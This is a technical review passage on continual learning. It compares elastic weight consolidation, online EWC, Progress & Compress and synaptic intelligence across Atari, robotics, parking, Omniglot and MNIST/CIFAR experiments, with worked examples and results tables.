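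Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-Rehearsal*, ran something close to the missing test. They taught a network Road Runner, Boxing and James Bond in that order, without returning to earlier games or using game-specific weights. For each new game, a temporary network learned to play over 20 million frames. A permanent network then learned to reproduce its outputs over another 20 million, while EWC protected the earlier games. EWC did poorly, and clearly worse than their own method, which trains on generated screens from the old games. Atkinson and colleagues attribute the better original result to the returns to earlier games and the two game-specific weights per unit. EWC did about as well as their method when the permanent network had to retain only which action to choose, not the estimated points, and trained for less time. They changed both conditions together, so it isn't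 clear which one helped.

### Shaking the weights

EWC may have fallen short of ten separate DQNs because the Fisher information misjudged which weights mattered. To check, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game, then added random noise to its weights while it played, drawing new noise at every time step. They recorded its score over ten full episodes for different amounts of noise. They show the results for Breakout and report the same pattern for the other games.

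Uniform noise, equally large on every weight, did the most harm. Noise scaled by the inverse of the Fisher information, which is small on weights with high Fisher values and large on weights with low ones, did less harm. EWC permits roughly this second kind of change, so the diagonal Fisher information was a useful guide to importance.

Another test added noise only in directions where the Fisher information was zero. The score fell as much as it did with inverse-Fisher noise, although it should not have changed under the approximation, in which the network's output does not depend on these directions. EWC therefore underestimates the importance of some weights and leaves them free to change.

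A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it outputs wx − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and that x = 1 and w = 0.5. The output is 0 and stays 0 if w changes slightly, so the gradient and the Fisher information are both zero. But if training on another game raises w to 1.5, the unit outputs 0.5 and the layers above it receive a new signal. The Fisher information measures sensitivity to small changes, but training on nine other games can change an unprotected weight a lot.

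### What retention costs

Like mean accuracy, the Atari total doesn't separate forgetting from failing to learn. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) measured the two separately on a simulated robot arm. The arm learned ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a peg, and then repeated the ten, practising each task for a million steps each time. The learning algorithm trains an *actor*, which chooses the movements, and a *critic*, which predicts the rewards and is needed only during training. EWC protected only the actor, and each task had its own output layer, or *head*.

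Their measure of *forward transfer* takes the continual learner's average success rate while training on a task, subtracts the average for a fresh network learning the same task, and divides the difference by one minus the fresh network's average. If the fresh network averages 0.5 and the continual learner 0.4, forward transfer is (0.4 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2. Negative values mean that earlier tasks made learning slower.

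| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Forgetting here is backward transfer with its sign reversed, so adding it to the final success rate gives the average success just after training. This was 0.78 for plain training, 0.62 for EWC and 0.45 for the uniform penalty. EWC kept nearly everything it learned but learned less than plain training. The uniform penalty retained tasks equally well, so the Fisher values helped by leaving the network freer to learn. PackNet, which freezes a portion of the weights after each task and trains the rest, avoided most of this loss in learning, but it needs to know the number of tasks in advance.

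Unlike the Atari agent, the robot didn't benefit from returning to a task. Forward transfer was lower on the second round of ten tasks than on the first for every method, though each repeated task started with a new head and the critic had since trained on other tasks.

Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021) saw this trade-off more clearly in *CORA*, where they trained agents on six Atari games, 50 million frames at a time, and went through the sequence twice. On their forgetting score, where lower is better, EWC got 0.7, plain training 5.6 and CLEAR, a method that replays stored experience, 1.1. But EWC held its scores on the early games and then failed to learn the later ones, which kept its forgetting score low because an agent can't forget a game it never learned. On six games with randomly generated levels, where they tested the agents on levels they had not trained on, EWC didn't reduce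 forgetting, scoring 2.5 against 2.2 for plain training and 0.7 for CLEAR.

### Parking a car four ways

EWC retained much less in a recent experiment on simulated parking. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to park in perpendicular bays, then in bays at 25° and 50°, and finally parallel to the kerb. Each task lasted 500,000 steps. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), discards its experience after each round of updates, so the agent had no replay buffer to help it retain earlier tasks. Backward transfer in the success rate was −0.904 with plain training, so the agent lost almost everything it had learned. The best setting of online EWC improved this only to −0.764.

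Lack of capacity can't explain the failure, because the same kind of agent did about as well as separate agents when the four tasks were interleaved. Raising λ from 0.5 to 10 hardly changed backward transfer. A much larger λ might have retained more, but Nolle and colleagues point out that others have struggled to find a strength that prevents forgetting and still allows learning. Forward transfer fell from 0.062 to 0.031 as λ rose from 1 to 10. Nolle and colleagues measured this as the success rate on a task before training on it, compared with an untrained network, so the fall doesn't directly show slower learning.

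*Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Cusack and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same tasks, suggests a possible cause. When the agent trained on each kind of parking separately, different weights in the first layer had high Fisher values for each kind. When it trained on all four in sequence, the important weights overlapped heavily and were mostly those that mattered for perpendicular parking, the first task. This overlap may not be useful sharing, because an agent that started with parallel parking learned none of the four successfully, which suggests that it was stuck with features from its first task. If every task relies on the same weights, there is no spare θ₂ to move, and protecting those weights is bound to interfere with learning new tasks.

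### Separate heads and long sequences

A network with a single output head cannot learn two tasks that require different answers to the same input. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Same State, Different Task* with images that each contain two digits. The first task was to name the top-left digit, and the second was to name the bottom-right one. With a single head, the network forgot the first task almost completely, even with EWC. With one head per task and EWC on the shared layers, it could keep both. The same conflict arises when a robot must go left for one goal and right for another from the same starting point. At test time, their agent tries its heads and gradually favours the one that earns the most reward, so it doesn't need to know the task in advance.

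In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) confirmed that separate heads matter in a game where two agents cook and deliver soup together. Each task is a new kitchen layout, which the agents practice for 100 million steps, and they know which kitchen they are in. A score of 1 equals the best one cook could do alone. Removing the separate heads cut the scores of EWC and two other methods to about a third. Protecting the critic as well as the actor helped EWC here, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues found the opposite with the robot arm.

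In the easiest kitchens, EWC scored 1.00 with forgetting of 0.02, while plain training scored 0.05 and PackNet 1.75. EWC's forward transfer was −0.58 in the easiest kitchens and −0.71 in the hardest. The penalty is not the only cause, since plain training also learned new kitchens more slowly than a fresh network did, with forward transfer of −0.32 in the easiest kitchens and −0.59 in the hardest.

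The number of tasks made a much bigger difference. On a sequence of ten easy kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and online EWC, which gradually fades the importance of older tasks, scored 1.55. On 100 kitchens, online EWC still scored 1.45, but EWC fell to 0.23. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the drop to the accumulated penalties, which left the shared layers too rigid to learn. The linear network that memorised random patterns had failed in the same way.

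## The dispute over the third task, and online EWC

With two tasks, EWC has one penalty and one anchor. From the third task on, it has to combine what it kept from earlier tasks, and the EWC paper left open how to do this. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that the learner could hold the network near its weights for both tasks A and B "either with two separate penalties or as one", since two quadratic penalties sum to one quadratic penalty. In December 2017, Huszár took this to mean that both old sets of weights serve as anchors. He argued that, under Bayes' rule, the latest weights should be the only anchor.

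### Applying the approximation twice

For three tasks, Bayes' rule reads

log p(θ | D_A, D_B, D_C) = log p(D_C | θ) + log p(θ | D_A, D_B) + constant.

The learner needs a formula for the posterior from A and B, but it discarded A's data before it started on B. All it has is the quantity it minimised while learning B, which is B's loss plus the penalty for A:

L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) F_A,i (θᵢ − θ_A,i)².

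Here θ_A stands for the weights at the end of training on A, and θ_B for those at the end of training on B. Huszár applies the Laplace approximation to this whole expression. Training on B ended at its minimum, so the slope at θ_B is zero. The penalty is quadratic and has the same curvature, λF_A, everywhere. B's loss adds a curvature of about λF_B. The penalty to use while learning C is therefore

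Σᵢ (λ/2) (F_A,i + F_B,i) (θᵢ − θ_B,i)².

The old anchor θ_A no longer appears, but it still has an influence because the penalty was pulling the network towards θ_A during the training that led to θ_B. Keeping a separate penalty around θ_A as well counts A's data twice, and the bias towards the earliest tasks persists as more are added.

### One weight, three tasks

The double counting can be seen with a single weight θ. Task A's loss has its minimum at 0 and task B's at 1, both with curvature 4, so the losses are 2θ² and 2(θ − 1)². Training on B with A's penalty minimises their sum, which puts the weight at 0.5.

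Two separate penalties would now be 2θ² and 2(θ − 0.5)², and their sum is lowest at 0.25. The single penalty is 4(θ − 0.5)², which has curvature 8 and is centred on 0.5. The true losses of A and B add up to 4(θ − 0.5)² + 1, so the single penalty is exact apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Merging the two separate penalties doesn't correct their centre, because the merged penalty also has curvature 8 but is still centred on 0.25. The dispute is therefore about where the anchor belongs, and the number of penalties affects only storage.

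A third task, C, has its minimum at 2 and the same curvature. Training on all three tasks together would put the weight at 1, the average of the three minima.

| Penalty while learning C | Final weight | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Share of A, B and C in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, anchored at the latest weight | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two, anchored at 0 and 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 2.72 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |

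With two anchors, A counts three times as much as B, although nothing about the tasks justifies treating them differently.

Huszár added that tuning can hide this bias. A larger λ for later tasks can counteract the extra weight on early ones, and an automatic search for the best λ might introduce this correction without anybody noticing. In the example, dropping A's penalty and doubling B's matches joint training exactly. With a single λ of 2/3 for both penalties, the two-anchor version also ends at 1, as joint training does, but that value suits only this particular C. If C's minimum were at −1, joint training would end at 0, while the two-anchor version would end at −0.17 with λ = 1 and at −0.29 with λ = 2/3.

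Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in a 2018 PNAS letter, *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. They accepted that the two forms differ once there are more than two tasks, and defended theirs by arguing that it works in practice. That doesn't rebut the derivation, and Huszár's point about tuning makes practical success weak evidence here. But Huszár's note contained no experiments, and his derivation is exact only where the losses are quadratic. In a deep network, the Fisher information from task A describes the loss near θ_A. The single penalty applies it around θ_B, where A's curvature may be quite different, and the learner can't measure that curvature without A's data.

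### A running importance that fades

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, adopted the single anchor and added a decay. Three people who had worked on the EWC paper were in the group, which called the result *online EWC*. It keeps one running importance R for each weight. When the network learns task k, it minimises

L_k(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) γRₖ₋₁,ᵢ (θᵢ − θₖ₋₁,ᵢ)²,

where θₖ₋₁ are the weights at the end of the previous task and γ is a constant, usually a little below 1. When the task ends, the learner computes the new task's Fisher information Fₖ and updates

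Rₖ = γRₖ₋₁ + Fₖ.

It then copies the current weights as the new anchor and discards the old one.

The decay was meant to handle a return to an earlier task. If a network trains on the same data a second time, the importance from the first visit should be subtracted from the total before the importance from the second is added. Huszár had proposed keeping a separate penalty for each dataset, with a corrected centre, so that the learner could remove any one of them. In the one-weight example, the corrected centre for B is (8 × 0.5 − 4 × 0)/4 = 1, which is B's own minimum. He noted that the learner could also use these penalties to estimate roughly how performance on each old task was changing. But with separate penalties, storage again grows with the number of tasks, and the learner has to recognise which task has come back. Schwarz and colleagues instead reduce all the stored importance slightly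 at each step. The learner then needs to detect only that the task has changed, which it can often do from a shift in simple statistics, such as the rewards in a game.

The decay also stops importance from growing without limit. Suppose every task adds 1 to a weight's importance. With γ = 1, the total reaches 50 after 50 tasks. With γ = 0.95 it is about 18.5, and it can never exceed 20.

In exchange, old tasks lose some protection. By the time the network learns its fiftieth task, the first task's importance has shrunk to 8% of its original value at γ = 0.95, and to 61% at γ = 0.99. The learner also no longer approximates training on all tasks together. With γ = 0.5 in the one-weight example, training on B ends at 0.67 and training on C at 1.43. In the final value, A counts for one seventh, B for two sevenths and C for four sevenths, and the loss on A is 4.08 instead of 2. Schwarz and colleagues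 call this "graceful" forgetting and consider it necessary in a network of fixed size.

They also rescaled each task's Fisher information to a common size before adding it to the total, so that a task with large Fisher values would not get more protection than the rest. They say the Fisher information is larger when the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) is more deterministic. That is true when the output is a number with a narrow Gaussian spread, but the opposite can happen in a network that chooses among a few options, as in the yes-or-no model whose Fisher information fell almost to zero as it became confident. Rescaling helps in either case, but it discards information that Bayes' rule would use, since a task with more data or a steeper loss should count for more.

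"Online EWC" can therefore mean Huszár's version, with a plain sum, or the version with decay and rescaling. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, from ICLR Blogposts, uses the name for Huszár's version. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* connects online EWC to variational continual learning. Changing the weight that method gives the data relative to its prior produces a family of methods, with online EWC as a limiting case.

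### One network to learn, one to remember

Schwarz and colleagues designed online EWC as part of a larger scheme with two fixed-size networks, called the *active column* and the *knowledge base*. Training alternates between two phases.

In the "progress" phase, the active column learns the new task with no penalty, while the knowledge base stays frozen. Connections at each layer feed the knowledge base's internal activity into the active column, which can then build on features learned earlier.

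In the "compress" phase, the active column stays frozen and the knowledge base learns to reproduce the column's output probabilities, a technique called *distillation*. Online EWC protects the knowledge base's earlier skills as it learns. The size of the distillation loss doesn't depend on how many points a game awards, so a single λ is more likely to suit every game.

Schwarz and colleagues compare the phases to day and night, with the night phase resembling the consolidation of memories during sleep. The scheme stores no data from earlier tasks, but the current task's images or game must remain available for the second phase. It may make a single pass over the tasks, but never over the examples.

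### Fifty alphabets

The main test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. A small convolutional network, a type suited to images, learned the alphabets one by one, training on each until it converged. Some runs went through the whole sequence up to five times. The table gives the average test accuracy over all 50 alphabets and the number of parameters each method stored.

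| Method | After one visit to each alphabet | After five visits | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| Progress & Compress, γ = 0.99 | 70.3% | 82.8% | 659,000 |
| A separate network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

Online EWC did at least as well as EWC with about a twenty-fifth of the storage. Its lead of 2.7 points after one visit is smaller than the standard deviation across different orders of the alphabets, which was 4.7 points for EWC and 3.2 for online EWC. In a separate run with the same λ for both methods, accuracy on the first alphabet declined about equally over the next 49 alphabets. So the experiment shows that a single fading penalty is good enough, but it can't show that Huszár's anchor is better, because the methods also differed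 in decay. Schwarz and colleagues had also tuned λ separately for each method. The best value was lower for EWC (12.5) than for online EWC (17.5), as expected if tuning compensates for EWC's accumulating penalties.

They chose these settings to maximise average performance after five visits, on validation images from all 50 alphabets. A learner making a true single pass over the tasks couldn't choose its settings this way, so the one-visit scores are not what such a learner would get.

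After one visit, all the penalty methods scored at least 18 points below separate networks. Progressive networks reached 86.5% but needed 108 million parameters. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new task's data, retained the first alphabet very well for about five tasks and then declined. It averaged 62.1% after one visit.

### When training stops early

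Schwarz and colleagues also found a case in which the original EWC retains more than online EWC. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of 30 units, on five permutations of the MNIST digits. They left the settings untuned to imitate a problem too hard for the network to solve fully. With 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, EWC ended with higher accuracy on the earlier tasks than online EWC. With 10,000 steps, EWC's protection of the first tasks made it harder to retain the more recent ones. Online EWC didn't retain the older tasks well, though it still outperformed plain training.

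Each step used 32 images, so 500 steps cover 16,000 images, about a quarter of the MNIST training set, and 10,000 steps cover the set more than five times. The theoretically correct anchor did worse in the short runs, which resemble a single pass over examples.

The likely reason is that the recursive argument holds only if the network reaches a minimum before the anchor moves. In the two-weight example, the first step on B moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8), because the penalty's gradient is zero at the anchor. Later steps return θ₁ to 0.98. If training stops after the first step, online EWC anchors θ₁ at 0.8 and no longer pulls it back towards 1, whereas EWC still has an anchor at 1. Although double counting is an error when training converges, it can help protect important weights when training doesn't converge.

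### Atari games and mazes

The reinforcement-learning experiments mainly tested whether earlier tasks help or hinder new ones. Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on up to five Atari games and then on one more. They reported the final score on the last game as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on that game alone, so 100% means the earlier games made no difference.

| Earlier games | Progress & Compress | Plain training | EWC | Online EWC |
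|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127% | 117% | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 129% | 125% | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | 125% | 117% | 53% | 49% |
| 4 | 129% | 105% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 128% | 98% | 54% | 57% |

The Progress & Compress figures are for the active column, which Schwarz and colleagues reset to random weights before each game. Without the reset, the benefit fell from 131% after one game to 101% after five.

Online EWC on its own learned new games no better than EWC, and both reached only about half the score of a fresh agent. Schwarz and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of penalties, but their results don't support this well. The full drop in score appeared after a single earlier game, before penalties could accumulate, and it didn't grow over the next four. A strong penalty from one game seems to have been enough. The decay in online EWC addresses a different problem, in which weights gradually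 become harder to change over dozens of tasks, as happened in the sequence of 100 kitchens.

In a longer run, the agents played six games in rotation, with five visits of 50 million frames to each. The knowledge base scored much better than EWC or online EWC on several games and about the same or slightly worse on the others. A lower γ sometimes improved the overall result because the agent could relearn a game on its next visit, but that benefit disappears in a single pass over tasks.

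The eight 3D mazes were more alike. In each, the agent had to reach a goal and collect objects on the way, and it learned seven before moving to the last. On the last maze, every method, including online EWC, learned faster and scored higher than an agent starting from scratch. Progress & Compress matched plain training, while online EWC gained less. A penalty on changing old weights hinders learning little when those weights already suit the new task.

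### What each method has to store

In the Omniglot experiment, EWC uses 11.1 million parameters. It stores an anchor and an importance for each of the network's roughly 111,000 convolutional weights, for each of 49 earlier alphabets, which comes to almost 10.9 million numbers. The network adds another 217,000.

Synaptic intelligence, which estimates importance during training instead of at the end of each task, stores one more number per weight than online EWC because it keeps a running total for the current task. The table gives the memory each method needs for the digit network, which has 478,410 weights, at four bytes per number.

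| Method | Numbers per weight while learning task k | Task 10 | Task 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, separate penalties | 2k − 1 | 36 MB | 381 MB |
| EWC, penalties merged into one | 3 | 5.7 MB | 5.7 MB |
| Online EWC | 3 | 5.7 MB | 5.7 MB |
| Synaptic intelligence | 4 | 7.7 MB | 7.7 MB |

The second row follows from the EWC paper's remark that a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. The merged penalty keeps each weight's total importance and the weighted average of its anchors, and it has exactly the same effect as the separate penalties. EWC therefore never needed storage that grows with the number of tasks. The only drawback of merging is that the learner can't remove or reweight one task later.

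A learner could instead use more memory to describe the curvature better. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, also update a single Gaussian after every task, but they approximate each layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices (a *Kronecker product*). The penalty can then account for how a change in one weight makes up for a change in another. For the 784 × 400 weights in the digit network's first layer, the full curvature matrix would have about 98 billion entries. The two small matrices have about 775,000 between them, or roughly two and a half numbers per weight, compared with one for the diagonal approximation.

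## Synaptic intelligence on split digits and images

After a task ends, EWC goes through the task's data once more to measure the curvature of the loss at the final weights. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed collecting similar information while the network trains. Each weight gets credit for its share of the fall in the loss, and weights with a lot of credit become hard to change. The method's name compares a weight to a synapse, the connection between two neurons, and "intelligence" refers to a few extra numbers stored with each weight.

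### Dividing up the fall in the loss

If every weight θᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by about

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i. Each term is one weight's contribution. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the path integral of the gradient:

L(end) − L(start) = Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ(t) θ′ᵢ(t) dt,

where θ′ᵢ(t) is the speed at which weight i is moving at time t. Synaptic intelligence takes minus each weight's integral, so that a weight that helped to lower the loss gets a positive number. Training moves in separate steps, so in practice the integral becomes a running sum:

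ωᵢ = −Σₜ gᵢ(t) × [θᵢ(t+1) − θᵢ(t)].

If the steps are small and the gradients exact, the ω values of all the weights add up to the total fall in the loss.

A large ω can mean that the loss is sensitive to a weight, or only that the weight travelled a long way. To separate the two, Zenke and colleagues replace the old task's loss with a quadratic for each weight, Ωᵢ(θᵢ − anchorᵢ)². Its minimum is where training ended, and it falls by exactly ωᵢ over the distance Δᵢ that the weight moved. This requires ΩᵢΔᵢ² = ωᵢ, so Ωᵢ = ωᵢ/Δᵢ². A weight that hardly moved would make this ratio blow up, so they add a small damping term ξ to the denominator. The importance accumulates over all past tasks:

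Ωᵢ = Σ ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ), summed over past tasks.

While the network learns a new task with loss L_new, it minimises

L_new(θ) + c Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − anchorᵢ)².

The constant c plays the role of λ in EWC. With an exact path integral, c = 1 would give old and new tasks equal weight. Zenke and colleagues expected c to be below 1 in practice, because noisy gradients make ω too large.

### The update loop

The method stores four numbers per weight: its current value, its anchor, the accumulated importance Ω and the running sum ω. The anchors start at the initial weights, and Ω and ω start at zero. In every training step, the learner does the following:

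1. Compute the gradient g of the new task's loss on the current batch, leaving out the penalty.
2. Add the penalty's gradient, 2cΩ(θ − anchor), and let the optimiser update the weights.
3. Add −g times the actual change in each weight to its ω.

When the task ends, it finishes with three more steps:

4. Compute the distance Δ between each weight and its anchor.
5. Add max(0, ω)/(Δ² + ξ) to Ω.
6. Copy the current weights into the anchors and reset ω to zero.

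The third step reuses a gradient that training already computes, so the method requires no extra pass through the data. The learner must still know when the task ends.

The 2017 paper doesn't mention the maximum in the fifth step. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, needed it to reproduce the published results, and found that the original code seems to apply a similar limit to the accumulated total. Without a limit, ω can turn negative when the penalty pulls a weight in a direction that raises the new task's loss, and the new task could then reduce the protection of the old ones. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), a study of language models, uses the same limit for this reason.

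### Task A, from the starting point

Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and trains on task A, whose curvatures are 10 and 0.1, with very small steps until it reaches the minimum at (1, 1). The θ₁ part of the loss falls from 5 to 0 and the θ₂ part from 0.05 to 0, so ω = (5, 0.05). Both weights moved a distance of 1. With ξ = 0, Ω is therefore also (5, 0.05), and with c = 1 the penalty is

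5(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.05(θ₂ − 1)².

This equals EWC's penalty with λ = 1, since half of 10 is 5 and half of 0.1 is 0.05. Training on task B would again end near (0.98, −0.80), the point joint training finds.

Zenke and colleagues proved more generally that synaptic intelligence without damping recovers the curvatures exactly if the loss is quadratic and its Hessian is diagonal. They point out that averaging squared gradients at the end of training, computed with the true labels, would fail here. At (1, 1) the model fits A's data perfectly, so every gradient is zero.

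### When the match breaks

The first assumption is that weights don't interact. The total fall in the loss depends only on where training starts and ends, but when weights interact, each one's share depends on the path between them. For example, the loss ½(3θ₁ + θ₂)² has curvature 9 along θ₁ and 1 along θ₂. From (1, 0), gradient descent with tiny steps moves θ₁ three times as far as θ₂ and ends at (0.1, −0.3). The ω values are 4.05 and 0.45, and the squared distances are 0.81 and 0.09. Dividing gives Ω = 5 for both weights, so the method protects them equally, whereas EWC would use 4.5 and 0.5, in proportion to the curvatures.

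Zenke and colleagues conclude that synaptic intelligence also recovers the diagonal of the Hessian for losses of this kind, in which only one combination of the weights matters. This is true if every weight's ω is divided by the same number. Their formula for Ω instead uses each weight's own distance as the divisor, which cancels out the difference between the weights. Damping restores some of that difference, and with ξ = 0.1 the two importances are about 4.5 and 2.4.

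The method also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the new task's loss. If a weight with curvature h covers a fraction m of the distance to that minimum, its estimated importance is Ω = h(1/m − ½). This equals the correct value, h/2, at m = 1, but is three times too large at m = ½ and 19 times too large at m = 0.1. Weights with low curvature move slowly, so stopping early inflates the importance of the weights that should stay free to change.

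A penalty from earlier tasks has the same effect as stopping training early. In the one-weight example with three tasks, A and B both have curvature 4, with minima at 0 and 1. A's penalty stops training on B halfway, at 0.5, so B gets an Ω of 6 when it should get 2. The accumulated Ω is 8 instead of 4, and training on C ends at 0.8 rather than the 1.0 that joint training would give. Zenke and colleagues say that their argument for the penalty holds only for two tasks, and they rely on experiments for longer sequences.

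The third problem is gradient noise. In plain gradient descent with step size γ, each step adds γ times the squared gradient to ω. A small-batch gradient is the true gradient plus random noise, and the square of the noise is never negative, so ω keeps rising even after the weight has reached the minimum and the loss has stopped falling. Suppose task A trains for 10,000 steps of size 0.01, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on both gradients. The noise adds about 0.01 × 0.1² × 10,000 = 1 to each ω. The two values end at about 6.3 and 1.05 instead of 5 and 0.05 (part of the excess for θ₁ comes from the finite step size), and their ratio falls from 100 to 6.

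In slides for their 2017 conference talk, Zenke and colleagues compared the sum of all ω values with the actual decrease in the loss for several batch sizes. They attributed the discrepancy to gradient noise and said that a multiplicative correction could fix it. A smaller c is such a correction, but it can't restore the ratio between the large and small importances in the example, because the noise added the same amount to both.

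### The 2017 experiments

The first experiment used split MNIST with one output head per task. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained on each pair of digits for 10 epochs in batches of 64, with c = 1 and ξ = 0.001. Each test image was classified using only the head for its pair of digits, so guessing would score 50%. Without the penalty, average accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance by the end of the sequence. With the penalty, accuracy on those tasks fell only slightly, averaged over ten runs.

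For permuted MNIST, Zenke and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units on ten permutations, for 20 epochs each in batches of 256. They chose c = 0.1 by a coarse search on held-out images and set ξ = 0.1. Accuracy stayed high throughout and ended slightly below that of a network trained on all the permutations together. It was about the same as EWC's, but they copied the EWC curve from the 2016 paper instead of rerunning the method. Benzing later ran both methods on ten permutations with a network of this size. Synaptic intelligence reached 97.2% and EWC 97.1%.

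Zenke and colleagues also measured how strongly the ω values of different tasks correlated. In the first layer, the values were uncorrelated with or without the penalty, as expected when every task scrambles the pixels differently. In the second layer, they became more correlated as the network learned more tasks without the penalty, but stayed largely uncorrelated with it. The researchers take this to mean that protected networks use different weights for new tasks. The EWC experiment on permuted digits had suggested the opposite for the upper layers, where the important weights overlapped between tasks. Both findings can hold, because ω measures how much changing a weight contributed to learning a task. A weight that already suits a new task and doesn't change gets a low ω, even if the network relies on it heavily.

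The hardest test used photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class. The network had four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and a separate output head for each task. It trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 and then learned five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. After the last task, the network with the penalty had similar accuracy on all six tasks. The network without it was less accurate the older the task was, and did better than the network with the penalty only on the final task.

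The protected network also did at least as well on new images as separate networks trained from scratch on each task, except on CIFAR-10. The separate networks did better on the training images, so they had probably overfitted their small datasets. Starting from protected weights seems to have improved generalisation as well as memory. An extra experiment that split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes supports this, since the penalty raised accuracy on the second task by about 4.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

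All of these experiments went through the tasks once, but made several passes over the examples within each task. Giving each task its own output head made the digit pairs and the photographs easier. Zenke and colleagues chose c for the photographs by running the whole sequence with several values.

### The same batch, used twice

Benzing's *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, published in 2022, examined how gradient noise affects synaptic intelligence. In the running sum ω, the same small batch determines the weight's step and supplies the gradient that multiplies it. If the true gradient is g and the batch adds noise σ, one step of plain gradient descent adds γ(g + σ)² to ω, which on average exceeds the true contribution by γσ². Zenke and colleagues had known that noise inflated ω, and Benzing asked how much of the method's success came from this inflation.

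He built two variants. The first multiplies each step by the gradient from a second, independent batch. The noise in the two batches is unrelated and averages out, which leaves an unbiased estimate of the path integral. The second uses only the difference between the two gradients, which is pure noise, so by the original reasoning it should be useless.

On permuted MNIST, the sum of the unbiased ω values almost matched the sum computed with the gradient of the entire training set, and was much closer to the real fall in the loss than the original method's sum. The bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased part, so most of what synaptic intelligence records is bias rather than the fall in the loss. The table gives final average accuracy on ten permutations and on the CIFAR sequence, with penalty strengths tuned separately for each method.

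| Importance measure | Batch size | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 256 | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Its noise alone | 256 | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Without the bias | 256 | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Square root of Adam's average | 256 | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 256 | 97.1% | 73.1% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 2,048 | 96.2% | 70.0% |
| Square root of Adam's average, corrected | 2,048 | 97.1% | 74.4% |

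Noise alone worked as well as the full method or slightly better, and removing the bias made the method worse. Benzing explains this through Adam, the optimiser used in the 2017 experiments. Adam keeps a running average v of each weight's recent squared gradients and divides the weight's step by √v. Each step therefore adds an amount proportional to (g + σ)²/√v to ω. The numerator is v on average, so the result is roughly proportional to √v. Since v is a rough estimate of the Fisher information, synaptic intelligence with Adam comes close to measuring the square root of what EWC measures.

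The measurements support this. The correlation between synaptic intelligence's importances and √v was almost 1 on permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task. The correlation fell on the later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty affected the weight updates, but returned to nearly 1 when Benzing switched the penalty off.

Large batches contain less noise, so the explanation predicts that they should hurt synaptic intelligence more than other methods. With 2,048 images per batch, the method lost 1 point on the digits and 4.4 on the photographs. An importance based directly on √v, with a correction for large batches, lost almost nothing. (Benzing raised the training on later CIFAR tasks from 60 to 600 epochs, because such large batches left only two updates per epoch.)

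Taking the square root matters fairly little. In the two-weight example, importances proportional to √10 and √0.1 differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. After tuning the strength, training on B gives a total loss of 0.28 on the two tasks, compared with 0.18 for EWC and 1.43 for the best uniform penalty. A rough ranking of the weights gives most of the benefit, which may be why methods with such different derivations score so similarly. Benzing knew of no theoretical reason to use the square root in these experiments.

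The same analysis suggests that the importance synaptic intelligence assigns to weights depends more on how the network trained than on the task. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, ω is a sum of squared gradients without the square root, and gives more weight to early training. A smaller dataset produces fewer updates per epoch, so the weights accumulate less importance. In the CIFAR sequence, the first task had ten times as many images as each of the others and trained for the same number of epochs, which should have given it extra, unintended protection. Benzing suggests that the effect could also explain why a large comparison of methods found that synaptic intelligence forgot more when the easy tasks came first.

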